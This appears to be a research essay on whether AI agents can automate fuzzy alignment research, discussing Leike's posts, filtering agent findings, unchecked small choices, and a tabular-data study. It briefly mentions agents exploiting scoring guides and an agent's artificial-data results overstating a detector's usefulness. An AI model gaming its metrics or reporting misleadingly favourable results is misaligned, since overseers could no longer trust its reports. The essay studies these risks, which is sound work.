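Leike's January post describes alignment research as a "hard fuzzy task" but argues that this needn't prevent its automation. Researchers can already measure progress in several parts of the field. For example, they can score weak-to-strong supervision by the performance gap recovered, and measure how aligned a model is by having another model try to provoke bad behaviour. In other parts, they could write a scoring guide, let agents optimise against it, and revise it whenever the agents find a way to exploit it.

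In April, Leike (2026) wrote on X that most alignment research is not very crisp and takes research taste to evaluate. He said this was why Anthropic had automated researchers work on weak-to-strong supervision in its first study of them. If they made progress there, agents could take on fuzzier problems that people can supervise only weakly. This is close to Carlsmith's plan, and the evidence for it is limited so far. Leike reported in January that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. His best guess was that the tasks with reliable labels don't benefit from reasoning, so they can't show whether the team's techniques help. In the first Anthropic study, a method that did well in the agents' experiments produced no clear gain on a production model.

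Leike also suggests that agents could manage without good taste by trying many ideas, including ones an experienced researcher would reject, then filtering the findings and replicating the most interesting ones. The success of this approach depends on the filter. Suppose agents produce 1,000 findings, of which 20 are worth pursuing. A filter that keeps 90% of the good findings and wrongly keeps 5% of the others would pass 18 good findings and 49 bad ones. People would have 67 findings to read instead of 1,000, but nearly three quarters of them would be bad. Replication would remove the flukes. It wouldn't remove findings that are true but unimportant, or that come from a flawed experiment that gives the same result each time.

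### Small choices in long tasks

According to a comment published with Leike's post, people can't isolate the fuzzy parts of research and check only those. An agent that writes code for an experiment also decides how to organise it, what to plot and which patterns to mention. A long task that looks crisp contains more of these choices than reviewers can practically check. Another concern in the comment, shared by Bowkis and colleagues, is that agents running on the same or closely related models may make the same bad choices.

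Most of these choices probably don't matter much, but a project can contain so many that at least one is still likely to change the conclusion. If an agent makes 500 independent choices and each has a 0.1% chance of changing the conclusion, the chance that at least one does is about 39%. If each has a 0.01% chance, the overall chance is about 5%. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and they must vary widely between projects.

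In the study of tabular data, the agent tested its detectors mostly on artificial changes to the data. The best detector scored 0.76 on these tests, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.60 on data that had changed in the real world. It lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Even if the code had no bugs and the score on artificial data was correct, a reader who saw only that score would have thought the detector much more useful than it was.

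AutoOPT's language model must also have made many small choices while it looked for a formula and wrote the proof. A bad choice might have lengthened the search or made the proof clumsy, but it couldn't have made the Lean theorem false, because the kernel checked the whole proof. The comment's argument therefore applies much more strongly to experiments than to proofs, although people still have to examine the choices in a theorem's statement and definitions.

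For an experiment, the nearest equivalent is to have others start again from the question and make their own choices. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the new agent found and used a dataset with real changes. The first agent had used such data only in a few final experiments. Both agents reported a negative result from experiments too small to support a strong conclusion. The second attempt cost another $3,000 in model time, and someone still had to compare the two papers and decide which differences mattered.
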